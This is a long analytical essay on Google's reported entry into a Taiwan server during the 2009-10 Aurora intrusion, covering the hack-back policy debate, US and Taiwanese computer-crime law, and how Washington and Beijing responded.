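A license would fit the evidence better. In *Hacking Back Without Cracking Up*, a 2016 paper for the Hoover Institution, Rabkin and Rabkin started from the enormous cost of data theft to American companies. They proposed that private clients pay licensed security firms to respond for them, and that the firms act only for clients willing to accept the risks. A whole industry, such as defense contracting, could hire a firm together.

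Licensing firms would give victims without Google's resources access to skilled investigators while keeping amateurs out. The Center was interested in licensing, and it separately suggested certifying companies for particular measures based on their technical ability. But O'Connor complained that the Center had not explained what qualifications a licensed firm would need or who would oversee it.

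Congress has considered a more general approach in the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which *Can Private Sector Hackbacks Work* (2023) describes as the most prominent recent proposal. The bill would give companies accused of unauthorized access an affirmative defense under the CFAA, so they could escape liability by proving that they had stayed within the bill's limits. When the bill's sponsors reintroduced it in 2019, some critics called it dangerous. Others thought it would make little difference to most companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019).

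The second criticism supports the view that Google was exceptional, because a right that few companies could use would mainly benefit those that already resemble Google. It is also possible to support active defense without endorsing Google's entry into the server. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that shipowners' private defenses had helped deter attacks at sea, and it wanted guiding principles for active defense online that excluded hacking back.

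*On Hacking Back* (Schneier, November 2025) quotes the former Justice Department lawyer John Carlin's view that US law still probably prohibits companies from accessing a hacker's systems without government authorization.

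## The case against repeating it

Michael Cloppert, who investigated intrusions at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, thought the server entry was "the wrong call". He wrote an op-ed about it within weeks for the blog of SANS, a security training organization, and admitted that he did not have all the details. Some of the first reactions were admiring, including Gizmodo's *Google Hacked the Chinese Hackers Right Back*, which called the entry "pretty awesome".

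Cloppert objected only to Google's entry into the server. He praised the company's public statement and was glad that Washington had at last asked Beijing to explain itself. During the Cold War, he wrote, a country caught spying faced political consequences, and this kept espionage within tolerable limits. Nobody had yet faced such consequences for spying through computers, so that kind of spying kept getting worse.

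### Was the evidence worth the risk?

As Cloppert understood it, Google entered the server to "assemble powerful evidence" that the attackers were in mainland China. He argued that such evidence rarely exists and that Google's staff should have known this. He was right that the server would not settle where the attackers were, as Google's own engineers conceded.

But Cloppert judged the entry only by that goal. He mentioned the 33 or so other victims in passing, without asking how Google had learned of them. If it learned of them from the server, some of those companies might otherwise have found out much later, or never. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, cited this benefit in defending such entries in *The Hackback Debate*, a collection of exchanges with two other lawyers, Kerr and Volokh. Baker expected a typical command-and-control machine to hold evidence about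 hundreds of compromised networks, most of whose owners did not know of the compromise.

Google could have taken the slower route of telling other companies which domain names the malware contacted, so they could search their own records for them. iSEC Partners found that the companies with the most effective response to Aurora had tracked the intruders through centrally stored logs. Still, the list of victims is the best answer to Cloppert, because without it Google would have had to guess whom to tell, and a warning sent to hundreds of companies could easily have reached the intruders as well.

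His argument about diplomacy was stronger. He concluded that Google could have had Washington's support without the risk of entering the server. Google had learned of the theft from its own network and of the break-ins to activists' email from its own service, so it could have announced both anyway. It's harder to know whether officials would have taken an attack on one company as seriously as a campaign against dozens.

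### Showing intruders what you know

Cloppert's most technical objection was that Google had shown the intruders how much it knew. Defenders recognize an intruder by traces such as tools, addresses and login credentials. Some change with every attack, so the most useful are those an intruder reuses for a long time.

Cloppert seems to have guessed that Google got into the server with credentials the intruders used for moving stolen data. If the guess was right, the intruders could have found Google's visit in the server's records, realized which credentials it had, and replaced them. Any other organization watching for the same credentials would then have lost track of the intruders.

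In 2020 the cybersecurity authorities of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave similar advice in joint guidance on responding to intrusions. In its summary, CISA (2020), the American agency, lists "touching adversary infrastructure" as a common mistake because it can tip off the intruder. It also warns that blocking the intruder's servers too early can leave defenders unable to see what the intruder is doing. In its version, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) tells defenders to collect their evidence first and then choose countermeasures that don't reveal they have found the intruder.

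The objection that a counter-investigation could alert the intruders also applies to legal steps, such as blocking a server from one's own network. Even a request to the server's owner could alert them if the owner responded by switching the machine off.

US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's newly founded command for operations on computer networks, had the same worry in 2010, after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables. The cables showed that the government knew which malware, addresses and domains certain intruders were using. Cyber Command expected those intruders to change their methods, according to the National Security Archive's *FOIA Release Reveals Fusion Cell Assessment of 2010 WikiLeaks Impact* (2020). It also expected other countries' spies to learn from the cables, according to Vavra's *Cyber Command was worried that WikiLeaks dump would burn Operation Aurora intel* (2020).

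At least one of the cables concerned Aurora, but the heavily redacted assessment mentions neither Aurora nor China. It is also a forecast, so it can't show how much the intruders changed.

The National Security Archive added that a defender may sometimes want to reveal what it knows, because the intruders then have to abandon tools and servers they have spent time building. But if the information leaks by accident, the defender cannot choose when to reveal it.

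Google chose when to announce the attack, and the malware was public soon afterward. By then, the intruders had little left to learn from Google's entry into one server. If the entry did harm by alerting them, it probably did so earlier, while Google was still investigating. Nobody has shown that the intruders took their servers offline on January 4 because they had noticed Google. If that was the reason, the entry deprived investigators of the chance to watch them for longer, though it may also have cut the thefts short.

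Google is still willing to reveal what it knows when it thinks the result is worth it. In February 2026 it shut down cloud projects and accounts that a suspected Chinese espionage group was using, and disabled the group's domains, according to Decipher's *Google Disrupts ‘Prolific, Elusive’ China-Linked Actor* (2026). The group almost certainly noticed. But the investigation began, by Google's account, with a suspicious process on a customer's server. The projects and accounts were on Google's own services, so Google could close them without breaking into anyone's computer.

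### The owner's weekend

In his reply to Evron, Valdis Kletnieks considered the owner of a server that intruders had used against 500 sites. The server suffers 197 return strikes over one weekend. The owner reports attacks from 198 locations to the national computer emergency response team, which cannot reach 143 of them to check whether they were only striking back.

Kletnieks was being sarcastic and made up the numbers, but the problem is serious. The owner cannot tell a victim from a thief, since both have entered without permission. The response team has to look for the original intruders among 143 strangers. Each victim who enters leaves the owner worse off, even if the victim had a good reason to enter.

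If the server Google entered held evidence of attacks on at least 33 other companies, and each of them had followed Google's example, at least 34 companies would have been inside its owner's machine. Each might have been able to read what the intruders had stolen from the others.

Cloppert hoped that Google's employees had not downloaded other companies' confidential information, especially source code. An engineer who copied the whole server as evidence could have unintentionally taken a competitor's secrets. None of the reporters wrote that this happened. The server owner's permission would not have removed the risk, because the owner had no right to hand over stolen files. Police would have to handle the same files, but they do not compete with the companies that lost them.

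Baker responded to the owner's complaint by arguing that the owner had already lost control of the machine. He asked what further harm a victim would do by collecting information about "the person who attacked them both". He called trashing the attacker's system "dumb" because the system was worth more as a source of intelligence.

This is a fair defense of one careful visitor who only reads, as Harris described Google, but it is less convincing for 197 visitors of mixed ability. An owner who loses their privacy to a thief has not given it up, and the machine may also hold private records belonging to the owner's customers.

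Eugene Volokh, a law professor who was open to a right of digital self-defense, pointed out that a computer hijacked for an attack might belong to a hospital, an airport or an emergency call center, and that the attack's victim might not be able to tell. Shutting down such a computer could kill someone, but reading its files is very unlikely to, so the danger depends mainly on whether the victim can be trusted to only read them.

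Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer crimes prosecutor, thought that intruders would exploit any right to strike back. If an intruder at computer A attacks computer D through B and C, the victim at D sees an attack from C and doesn't know about A. An intruder who wants to harm C can so attack several victims through it and wait for them to retaliate. Kerr called this a "bankshot attack". Two innocent companies could even end up attacking each other.

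In a bankshot, an intruder routes an attack through a third party's computer so that the victims will strike back at it. Kerr had destructive counterattacks in mind, and the trick does less damage if the victims only read the computer's files, but reading them could still get the victims into trouble. An intruder might route an attack through a government ministry, for instance, and leave the victim to explain why it had been reading the ministry's files. An investigator who asks the computer's owner for help avoids this risk, so the bankshot is an objection to unauthorized entry, not to counter-investigation in general.

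### Companies unlike Google

Even readers who trust Google with someone else's server may not trust every other company with one. *Shot in the Dark* (Parker, 2022) tests the idea of private counter-hacking on a hypothetical case involving Sony Pictures, which North Korean hackers attacked in 2014 over a comedy about their leader. In the scenario, Sony makes a sequel, finds intruders planting ransomware, and tries to disable their command-and-control server.

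If all goes well, Sony saves tens of millions of dollars. But it may have misidentified the attackers, who could be a Russian gang imitating the North Koreans. Or it may identify them correctly but hit the wrong machine, which Parker called "good attribution, bad aim". Some intruders pass through as many as 30 computers on the way to a target, and the one Sony disables might belong to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur. Even if Sony hits the right machine, it may provoke a government that can do it far more damage than the ransomware would have done.

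Parker did not discuss Aurora, and only part of the example applies to it. Google reportedly wanted to read a server, not disable one, and a mistake about who the attackers are matters less if the purpose of the entry is to identify them. A mistake about the machine still exposes an innocent owner to intrusion. Any company that publicly accuses a state risks retaliation, however it got its evidence, and Google would have faced that risk even if it had never accessed a server in Taiwan.

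Parker objected that Huang's self-help privilege would let companies enter networks without an official's approval. A company under attack would decide for itself what was necessary and proportional, and some would decide badly. Parker conceded that strict liability might make companies more careful under Huang's plan than under the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. But the bill is stricter in one respect, since it does not allow a company to enter an intermediary's network intentionally. If the server in Taiwan belonged to an intermediary, as seems likely, the bill would not have covered Google's entry.

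Parker wanted the FBI to approve each operation in advance and to be able to stop it at any time. The FBI might come to trust Google, Microsoft and a few security firms, while most companies would not get approval. Huang had already objected that officials would have to decide when they knew least. That is a real drawback, but Google had about four weeks before its announcement, so it could probably have waited a few days for an answer. Parker admitted that the FBI might refuse every request, in which case companies would be no worse off than before.

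Entering another party's computer would still be risky even with approval. John Carlin, the former Justice Department lawyer whom Schneier quoted, advised even authorized companies to be cautious because they could misidentify the attacker, cause collateral damage or provoke retaliation.

### A license that stops at the border

*Private active cyber defense and (international) cyber security* (Broeders, 2021) called Google's entry "a gamble that paid off". Google began its partnership with the US government only after it had broken in, so it could not have known how officials would react, and the next company to try this could not count on the same favorable response.

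Broeders, a Dutch scholar of internet governance, also answered Glosson, who had seen none of the harm that critics feared, by pointing to Microsoft. Between 2010 and 2014 Microsoft took down at least nine botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and knocked up to five million unrelated websites offline in the process. Microsoft is about as capable as Google, so skill is not a complete safeguard. But Microsoft was disrupting other people's systems, which Google is not known to have done in Taiwan.

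Broeders mainly criticized seven proposals from Washington think tanks and commissions, along with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. Many of them would have the government certify or license companies, to combine private skill with public authority. He thought this might work within the United States but not abroad, because the owner of a server in Taiwan never agreed to be governed by an American license, and Taiwanese law would still apply.

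A license could make matters worse, because the more closely a company works with Washington, the more easily Beijing can call it an arm of the American state. Parker found a similar problem in the Rabkins' plan to use licensed firms. Under international law, a state is responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and a company deputized by the FBI would probably meet that test. Parker doubted, however, that an approved operation would ever be harmful enough to break international law. The remaining problem is political, which is what worried Broeders most.

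The United States could not rely on its allies for support either, since most of its European allies have signed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which opposes private hacking back. Broeders expected that if the United States claimed an exception for its own companies, China would eventually claim one too. A Chinese company that believed it had been robbed could then cite Google as a precedent for entering a server in California. Google would not have set that precedent if it had gone to the Taiwanese police instead.

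## Whether entering the server was legal, and why nobody was charged

If Google entered the server in Taiwan without permission, it probably committed a crime under US law, though a minor one. Huang reached that conclusion in 2014, and the text of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) mostly supports it. Prosecutors never charged the company, which is harder to interpret. Huang took the lack of charges as a sign of official approval, but had very little evidence for this.

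### Applying the CFAA

The offense that best fits the reports is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". Prosecutors would have had to prove every element of that offense.

Intent would have been the easiest element to prove. Prosecutors would have had to show that Google's engineers meant to enter the server, even if they meant no harm, and nobody has suggested that they entered it by accident.

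Courts treat practically any computer connected to the internet as "protected", regardless of how secure it is. The statute's definition expressly includes computers outside the United States, as Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, points out in an essay on hacking back. Those computers have to affect American commerce or communication, but a server in Taiwan that received files stolen from a company in California would surely qualify. Huang was inconsistent about this. In one footnote he thought it unclear whether courts would extend the definition to computers overseas. In another he treated the point as settled, citing the case of a man in Russia who had broken into computers in Connecticut, which is the reverse of what Google reportedly did.

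The requirement of obtaining information is also easy to meet. Huang compared reading the server's logs to logging into someone else's email account and reading the messages, which a federal appeals court called a clear violation in 2011. By that standard, Google's engineers obtained information as soon as they saw which other companies the intruders had attacked, even if they copied nothing.

The remaining element is authorization, which the CFAA does not define. Courts therefore use the word's ordinary meaning, and a company that enters a stranger's server without permission has no authorization in that sense. Aspen Digital suggests that the company's reasons for entering may not matter. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use a computer does not break this part of the law by using it for a bad purpose. By the same logic, a good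 purpose would not excuse someone who had no right to be there.

Google might have argued that it was defending its property, but the CFAA has no exception for that. Huang thought courts could in principle read one into the statute, but that Google would probably have failed to persuade them to. He cited Orin Kerr's argument that judges borrow traditional defenses for traditional crimes, whereas hacking is a modern offense for which Congress wrote its own exceptions. In a lawsuit for trespass, a defendant can sometimes argue that interfering with someone else's property was a reasonable way to protect their own, but the legal appendix to the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security's study warns that the same act might still violate the CFAA. The defense would also have been a poor fit for Google's actions, because the company reportedly entered the server only to gather evidence.

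### How serious an offense

Huang classed the offense as a misdemeanor, with a maximum of one year in prison for a first conviction. This assumes that Google only read what it found. The CFAA punishes damage more severely, which it defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. The maximum could have risen to ten years if "taking over" the server meant locking the intruders out, or if Google switched off a control server on January 4, but nobody has shown that Google did either.

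Even reading information on a server can be a felony, because the maximum sentence rises to five years if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000. Huang did not consider this provision when he assessed Google. A server's logs might be worth less than that, but source code stolen from a defense contractor could easily be worth more. The seriousness of the offense therefore depends on what the engineers looked at, which nobody outside Google knows. According to the Center's legal appendix, intercepting other people's traffic may also violate federal wiretap law, which would matter if Google had watched stolen files arriving on the server.

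Huang thought the server's owner could not have sued successfully. A private plaintiff under the CFAA has to show a particular kind of harm, such as a loss of at least $5,000, a physical injury or a threat to public safety. The owner could also have sued for trespass, probably in California, where Google's staff and equipment were. But California courts require the visitor to have impaired the computer. In 2003 the state's supreme court held that a few thousand unwanted emails had not impaired Intel's system. A federal court had earlier ruled for eBay against a company whose software queried eBay's site 80,000 to 100,000 times a day. Entering a server to read some files looks more like the Intel case.

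Huang was right about trespass but too confident about the $5,000 loss threshold. The CFAA counts the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss, so an owner who noticed a strange login and hired investigators might soon have spent that much. The owner would still have had to find out that Google had entered the server, and to separate the cost of responding to Google's entry from the cost of responding to the original break-in.

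### If someone gave permission

Google would have committed no offense under this part of the CFAA if the owner had consented and Google had stayed within what the owner allowed. It might not have needed permission if the server showed its contents to every visitor, as an ordinary website does. Similarly, in *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) consider access to open hacker forums generally permissible because visitors do not bypass any access controls.

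If Taiwanese police had seized the data and passed it on, Google would not have accessed the server. If the police had invited Google's engineers to log in, the legality is less clear. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorized investigations by American law enforcement agencies only, so Google would have had to argue that Taiwanese law allowed the police to authorize the access. That sounds like a good argument, and an American prosecutor would have had little reason to contest it.

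The exemption might have protected Google if the FBI had asked it to enter the server. But according to The New York Times, Google told American officials only after it had done so, which was too late for them to authorize it.

### Following the robber home

Harris was more lenient, concluding that Google had broken no law by tracing the intrusion to its source. He compared the company to a homeowner who follows a robber home, which is not a crime. He thought Google would have broken the law if it had removed or deleted data from the server.

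He was right about tracing, because Google could have followed the connections in its own logs to an address in Taiwan without entering anyone else's computer. But the homeowner in the comparison follows the robber home and stays outside. If "Google broke in to the server", as Harris's own source put it, the company also went inside. The server probably belonged to an intermediary rather than to the intruders.

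Harris also put the point at which an intrusion becomes illegal too late. Under the CFAA, reading a file without authorization counts as obtaining information, so an intruder does not have to delete anything to commit an offense. Google came back with evidence to share, so it must have obtained information. The former official who spoke to Harris thought the decision had carried legal risk, and the statute supports that view.

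### From "not charged" to "approved"

Huang inferred the government's approval from two public statements by Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state. On January 12, 2010, she drew attention to China's behavior. In a speech on January 21, she named Google as a positive force for internet freedom and urged American companies to take a stand against censorship. The State Department released translations in seven languages, including Chinese. Huang thought Clinton was "essentially communicating" that there would be no criminal investigation of Google.

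This reads too much into Clinton's words. She did not mention the server in either statement, and she made the first one two days before The New York Times reported the server entry. She may have known about it, since Google had briefed her, but her audience did not. A company can deserve praise for resisting censorship and still have broken the law in a separate matter. The Justice Department decides whether to bring federal charges, and Huang cited no statement from it.

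In 2016 the Center wrote that government agencies "chose not to take action against Google" and had praised the value of its investigative efforts. Its only source was the passage in which Huang made his inference. Huang had predicted that Google was unlikely to face charges, and the Center reported this as a decision that agencies had made. Neither Huang nor the Center offered evidence that a prosecutor had considered charging Google and decided against it.

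There are several ordinary reasons why prosecutors might not have acted:

- The server's owner may never have complained.
- Proving the case would probably have required records from Taiwan or testimony from Google's own engineers.
- Google was a victim and an important witness in the investigation of the intruders, and charging it might have discouraged other victims from calling the FBI.
- The likely charge was a misdemeanor.

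All of these are compatible with prosecutors believing that Google broke the law. The Center itself noted that the government kept warning companies that it could prosecute them for similar measures.

Prosecutors can no longer bring federal charges over Google's entry into the server. They generally have five years to do so, and Google must have entered the server between mid-December 2009 and January 12, 2010, so the deadline passed by January 12, 2015. A judge can extend the deadline by up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad, but even that extension would have ended by January 2018.

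Harris's excerpt appeared on November 16, 2014, about a month before the earliest of these dates. Prosecutors could then read a former senior intelligence official's statement that Google had broken in, but they brought no public charge. This suggests they had little interest in the case, though one anonymous quotation would not have given them much evidence.

### Taiwan's law

A US decision not to prosecute would not have bound Taiwan. Nuala O'Connor made this point in her separate comments on the Center's study, objecting that a policy of not prosecuting companies had to take account of other countries' computer crime laws.

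Article 358 of Taiwan's Criminal Code makes it an offense to get into another person's computer without good reason by entering their password, breaking the computer's protection or exploiting a flaw. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The article does not exempt companies pursuing a thief, although Google could have argued that it had a good reason.

Taiwanese prosecutors can bring this charge only if the victim files a complaint. The server's owner may not have noticed Google's entry, or may have noticed but preferred not to reveal that Chinese intruders had been using the machine. The owner's identity is unknown, so it is also unclear who was entitled to file a complaint.

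Neither The New York Times nor Harris mentioned any reaction from the Taiwanese authorities, so it is unclear from their accounts whether the police investigated Google, helped it, or never heard from it. The lack of a reported protest is poor evidence that Taiwan consented. The government might have complained privately, or been glad to see someone expose Chinese intruders.

Taiwan would have had trouble bringing Google's engineers to trial. The Center's legal appendix cites the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig's suggestion that the United States would generally honor an extradition request from an ally affected by a private hack-back. But the United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan. Engineers who lived in Taiwan or later traveled there would have faced a greater risk of prosecution.

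### The banks and the Iranian servers

A case from 2013 suggests that American victims who hack back cannot count on the authorities to ignore it. A Bloomberg article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *FBI probes whether banks hacked back as firms explore cyber offensive* (2014), reported that the FBI was looking into whether hackers working for American financial institutions had disabled servers that Iran was using to attack banks' websites.

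Two people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that JPMorgan Chase had advocated such a move at a closed meeting in February 2013. A spokeswoman for the bank said no action was ever taken. According to CBS News, the proposal raised many legal questions, "but somebody shut down the servers". The FBI was trying to find out who did it.

Some accounts place the servers in Iran, but Bloomberg's article says only that Iran was using them. Huang described the attackers as routing their traffic through hijacked data centers, so the machines may have belonged to third parties, as the server in Taiwan probably did.

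If Bloomberg's sources were right, the FBI was willing to investigate American companies that had been attacked, even though the suspected attacker was a hostile state. An FBI spokeswoman quoted in The Hill's *Major banks probed for revenge-hacking Iran* cautioned companies against "taking offensive measures in response to being hacked". This weakens Huang's reading of the Google case, because it shows that the government had no general policy of tolerating retaliation.

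Google, however, reportedly looked inside a server and left its contents alone, whereas somebody disabled the servers that Iran was using. Disabling a server is easier to notice and carries heavier penalties under the CFAA. Google also took its findings to the authorities, while the FBI apparently had to look for whoever had shut down the others.

The inquiry seems to have ended quietly. In October 2016 the Center wrote that the government had not prosecuted any company for active defense similar to Google's. Representative Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, had told Bloomberg that the situation was "kind of a Wild West" and that some victims might be acting without the government's permission. A company that hacked back risked an investigation but appears to have had little chance of being convicted.

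### American law and policy in 2026

The CFAA still prohibits a company from entering an intruder's server on its own initiative. Raghavan and colleagues, lawyers at Crowell & Moring, say that as a rule of thumb, companies may do as they like on their own networks but take on legal risk when they go beyond them. They warn that even reconnaissance of an attacker's infrastructure could violate the law. Aspen Digital thinks beacons that report back from an attacker's computer are probably illegal too unless the government authorizes them, although a company might argue that the thief carried the beacon there.

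Companies can lawfully get some of what Google wanted. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows a company to monitor another company's systems with written consent, so a victim today could ask a firm like Rackspace for that consent and then look for the intruders on its server. Companies can also seek court orders, such as the 2020 order that let Microsoft disable the control servers of Trickbot, a large malware operation. But Huang warned that such orders cannot reach a server outside the United States unless it uses an internet address that an American organization administers. For many foreign servers, a company would still need help from the owner or the local police.

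American policy has changed more than the statute has. In March 2026 the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks". *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, described the strategy as a statement of intent that would probably require legal changes. In May, Raghavan and colleagues reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration was not asking companies to conduct offensive operations.

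His assurance was out of date by August 12, when President Trump signed a memorandum setting up a program to authorize companies to carry out "Cyber Surveillance and Cyber Effects Operations" against certain transnational criminal organizations. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice will lead the program, according to *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026). *Trump admin empowers private US firms to go after transnational cybercriminals* (Robles, 2026) reports that the government will vet the companies and direct their work. Authorizing companies is different from asking them to act, but the government now plans to let them do things for which it could otherwise prosecute them.

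A president cannot amend the CFAA by memorandum. The program presumably relies on the exemption for lawfully authorized law enforcement, which Aspen Digital thought might allow federal agencies to deputize private firms. If so, a company is protected only while it acts within the government's authorization. Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, expects much to depend on how the government implements the program and how much risk companies are willing to take.

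Google's entry into the server would only partly fit the program. The program permits surveillance, which includes reading an intruder's server. But it targets what Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes as suspected foreign criminal hacking groups, and Google came to believe that it was dealing with the Chinese state. In December 2009, Google did not yet know who the intruders were. A company in that position today would need approval before entering the server. It might get approval to investigate a criminal gang and then have to stop when the evidence pointed to a government.

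Other governments do not have to accept the program. In *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, Roussey (2026) argued that private hack-backs are unacceptable from France's point of view and that the global community should not allow them.

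## How Washington and Beijing responded

In 2010 Chinese officials rejected Google's accusation of hacking, and they objected more strongly when the company stopped censoring its Chinese search results. They do not appear to have commented publicly on the server in Taiwan. American officials also found censorship easier to discuss than hacking, because nobody had to prove who was responsible for the censorship.

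Much of the evidence comes from cables the US embassy in Beijing sent to Washington, which WikiLeaks later published. The embassy's notes on Chinese press briefings are good evidence of what officials said. Its reports of private conversations are weaker evidence because they usually pass on the opinion of one unnamed contact.

### The first week

Hillary Clinton responded on January 12, the day of Google's announcement. In a statement printed in The Hill's *Clinton wants Google explanation from China*, she said that Google had briefed the government on "these allegations" and that "we look to the Chinese government for an explanation", but she did not say that the allegations were true. State Department spokesman P.J. Crowley said Google had been in contact before the announcement, but he left it to the company to explain its decision, according to International Business Times' *U.S. and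 Google take hard line on China Web censorship*.

Congress was less guarded. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, commended Google the next day and said its refusal to censor set an example for businesses and governments. Her statement, *Pelosi Statement on Google Announcement on China* (Pelosi, 2010), also referred to attacks on "more than 30 other companies", although Google had publicly mentioned only "at least twenty". The New York Times did not report the list of 33 victims until January 14, so the higher figure was already circulating in Washington, perhaps through Google's briefings or other press reports.

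The first Chinese officials to contact Google were from the State Council Information Office, which oversees online content. The filter on Google.cn had failed for several hours on January 13, and the office asked Google's staff in China whether they had switched it off on purpose. Google blamed a technical problem, and the office accepted this. As of January 14, the government had still not raised Google's announcement with the company, according to U.S. Embassy Beijing's *Google Day 2* (2010).

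U.S. Embassy Beijing's *January 14 MFA Press Briefing* (2010) describes how Jiang Yu, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, faced a "barrage of questions" about Google. She replied that China's internet was open, that foreign internet companies were welcome, and that Chinese law prohibited hacking. When a journalist asked whether the government had attacked activists' email accounts, she repeated that the law prohibited hacking, and she avoided a follow-up question about whether government hackers had to obey it. She referred questions about an investigation to the "relevant authorities". One journalist complained that nobody could find out who these were, and Jiang suggested faxing the questions to her ministry. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China says its Web open, welcomes Int'l companies* (2010), led with the openness of the Chinese internet.

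Clinton discussed the intrusion with a Chinese diplomat on January 14, and the next day Crowley said the United States would probably deliver a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, early the following week, according to Benton's *China plays down Google dispute but U.S. concerned*. On January 19, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, Ma Zhaoxu, said the United States had made no formal representations about Google or internet freedom, according to U.S. Embassy Beijing's *January 19, 2010 MFA Press Briefing* (2010).

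Kurt Campbell, an assistant secretary of state, told reporters at about the same time that the two governments had already held "multiple meetings" on the matter, according to domain-b's *US in talks with China over web freedom, says official* (2010). He and Ma could both have been right, since diplomats can discuss a complaint without formally lodging it. On January 22 the State Department still only intended to complain, according to Bodeen's Associated Press report, *China: Clinton Internet speech harms ties with US* (2010). It is unclear whether the department ever delivered the démarche.

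### Why Washington was cautious

The Obama administration held back mainly because it was unclear who was behind the intrusion. The New York Times reported that Google's lack of proof against the Chinese government, together with worries about confronting China on weak evidence, had "frozen" the administration's response. By January 14, President Obama had not commented publicly on the intrusion, and the White House had not publicly demanded a Chinese investigation.

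The US government had been in a similar position about two years earlier, when intruders attacked computers used by the office of the defense secretary. American officials could not pinpoint the attacker, but they privately warned China that the United States would not tolerate attacks that seemed aimed at its national security leadership. Officials can give a private warning on weaker evidence than a public accusation requires, because they do not have to defend the evidence in public.

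U.S. officials publicly avoided saying who was responsible. Commerce Secretary Gary Locke referred to an intrusion "that Google attributes to China", eWeek reported. Crowley said every country had to keep its part of the network secure, wherever an attack came from. By that standard, China owed an explanation even if foreign criminals had hijacked Chinese computers.

This approach was weak because it left the investigation to the main suspect. McDonald (2010), in *Google complaint highlights China-based hacking*, pointed out that investigators would need China's cooperation to confirm the source of the attack. By then, in early February, Beijing had not responded to Clinton's request for an investigation. Google's entry into the server had not removed the need for China's cooperation, because the trail ended on the mainland.

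China openly required censorship, so the White House could take a position on it. On January 14, White House spokesman Robert Gibbs said Obama supported Google's decision to stop censoring, while the administration was still avoiding any judgment about the hacking.

Better evidence might not have made Washington much bolder. It was also arguing with Beijing about China's currency, American arms sales to Taiwan and a visit by the Dalai Lama, and it wanted China at international talks on Iran's nuclear program. Officials also didn't want to appear to be working for Google. Alec Ross, an adviser to Clinton, said the State Department was "not the foreign policy arm of Google", according to Space Daily.

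### Clinton's speech and the replies to it

Clinton went further in her January 21 speech on internet freedom, asking the Chinese authorities for a thorough review of the intrusions. She said that both the investigation and its results should be transparent, RFE/RL reported. She also named China among the countries where threats to the free flow of information had increased over the previous year.

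Until then Beijing had tried to play down the dispute. Benton's *China Paints Google Issue as Not Political*, a summary of a New York Times report, described officials who had not expected Google's announcement, treated the matter as a business dispute, and did not want it to become a referendum on censorship. He Yafei, a vice foreign minister, said on the day of the speech that linking the case to US-China relations would be an "over-interpretation".

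On the morning of January 22, the head of the Foreign Ministry's US division told an American diplomat that the ministry had noticed the speech did not mention specific Chinese cases or individuals, and was "very happy about that". But a few hours later, Ma issued a statement saying that the United States had made unjustified accusations and was harming relations. In *Secretary's Internet Freedom Speech* (2010), the U.S. Embassy in Beijing inferred that the order to take a harder line had come from higher up.

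Foreign Ministry spokesperson Ma Zhaoxu mostly defended China's internet policy. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Ma Zhaoxu's Remarks on China-related Speech* (2010), he answered a question about Clinton's criticism of internet restrictions by saying that China had 384 million internet users and 180 million blogs. He repeated that Chinese law banned hacking and that China was a leading target of it. *Global Times*, an English-language Communist Party newspaper, called Clinton's appeal "information imperialism". By January 25, the state press was portraying the United States as trying to dominate the world's flow of information, according to OpenNet Initiative's *China Rebukes U.S. Calls to Investigate Hacking* (2010).

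The campaign had limits. One contact told the embassy that President Hu Jintao had given general guidance that the issue should not cause major disruption to relations with the United States. This is one person's account of private discussions among China's leaders, but it fits what He Yafei had said in public.

China also postponed two meetings with American officials on information technology due in Washington in early February, saying that key officials were unavailable. The U.S. Embassy in Beijing could not tell whether Google was the real reason. The Foreign Ministry also summoned Swedish diplomats to protest their foreign minister's support for Clinton's speech on internet freedom, according to the embassy's second *Google Update* (2010), a cable of January 29. Sweden had no known part in Google's investigation or accusation.

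### Beijing's position

Chinese officials relied first on the law. Ma said on January 19 that foreign companies should obey China's laws and respect its culture and traditions, and that Google was "no exception", according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese official calls Chinese internet open in response to Google*. Human Rights Watch's *China Google decision shows government intransigence* (2010) quotes Li Yizhong, the minister of industry and information technology, warning on March 12 that a company that disobeyed Chinese law was "unfriendly" and "irresponsible" and would have to bear the consequences.

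Beijing's argument was consistent on censorship. Google had agreed to filter its results when it opened Google.cn in 2006. It could argue that the rules were unjust, but it could hardly deny that it was refusing to follow them. Beijing's argument did not address the accusation of hacking.

Chinese officials at first avoided the question of hacking and later denied the charge outright. On January 24 the industry ministry called any suggestion that the government had taken part in cyberattacks "groundless". According to Xinhua's *Accusation of Chinese government's participation in cyber attack "groundless"* (2010), the ministry's spokesman called China the biggest victim of hacking. Official figures showed that overseas sources controlled more than a million Chinese internet addresses, and that hackers had tampered with more than 42,000 websites the previous year.

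A month later Qin Gang, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, called Google's January 12 statement groundless. *China Blasts 'Groundless' Google Hack Claims* (2010), a Reuters report republished by Internet News, described this as the first direct rejection of the company's allegations. Qin also dismissed reports tracing the attacks to two Chinese schools. Xinhua's *China denies govt links to cyber attacks on Google* (2010) quoted him calling such accusations "irresponsible and calculating".

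A Xinhua commentary added that outsiders could easily take over Chinese people's computers and make an attack look Chinese. This was fair, and consultants who spoke to McDonald made the same point, but it does not explain the attackers' interest in Tibetan activists.

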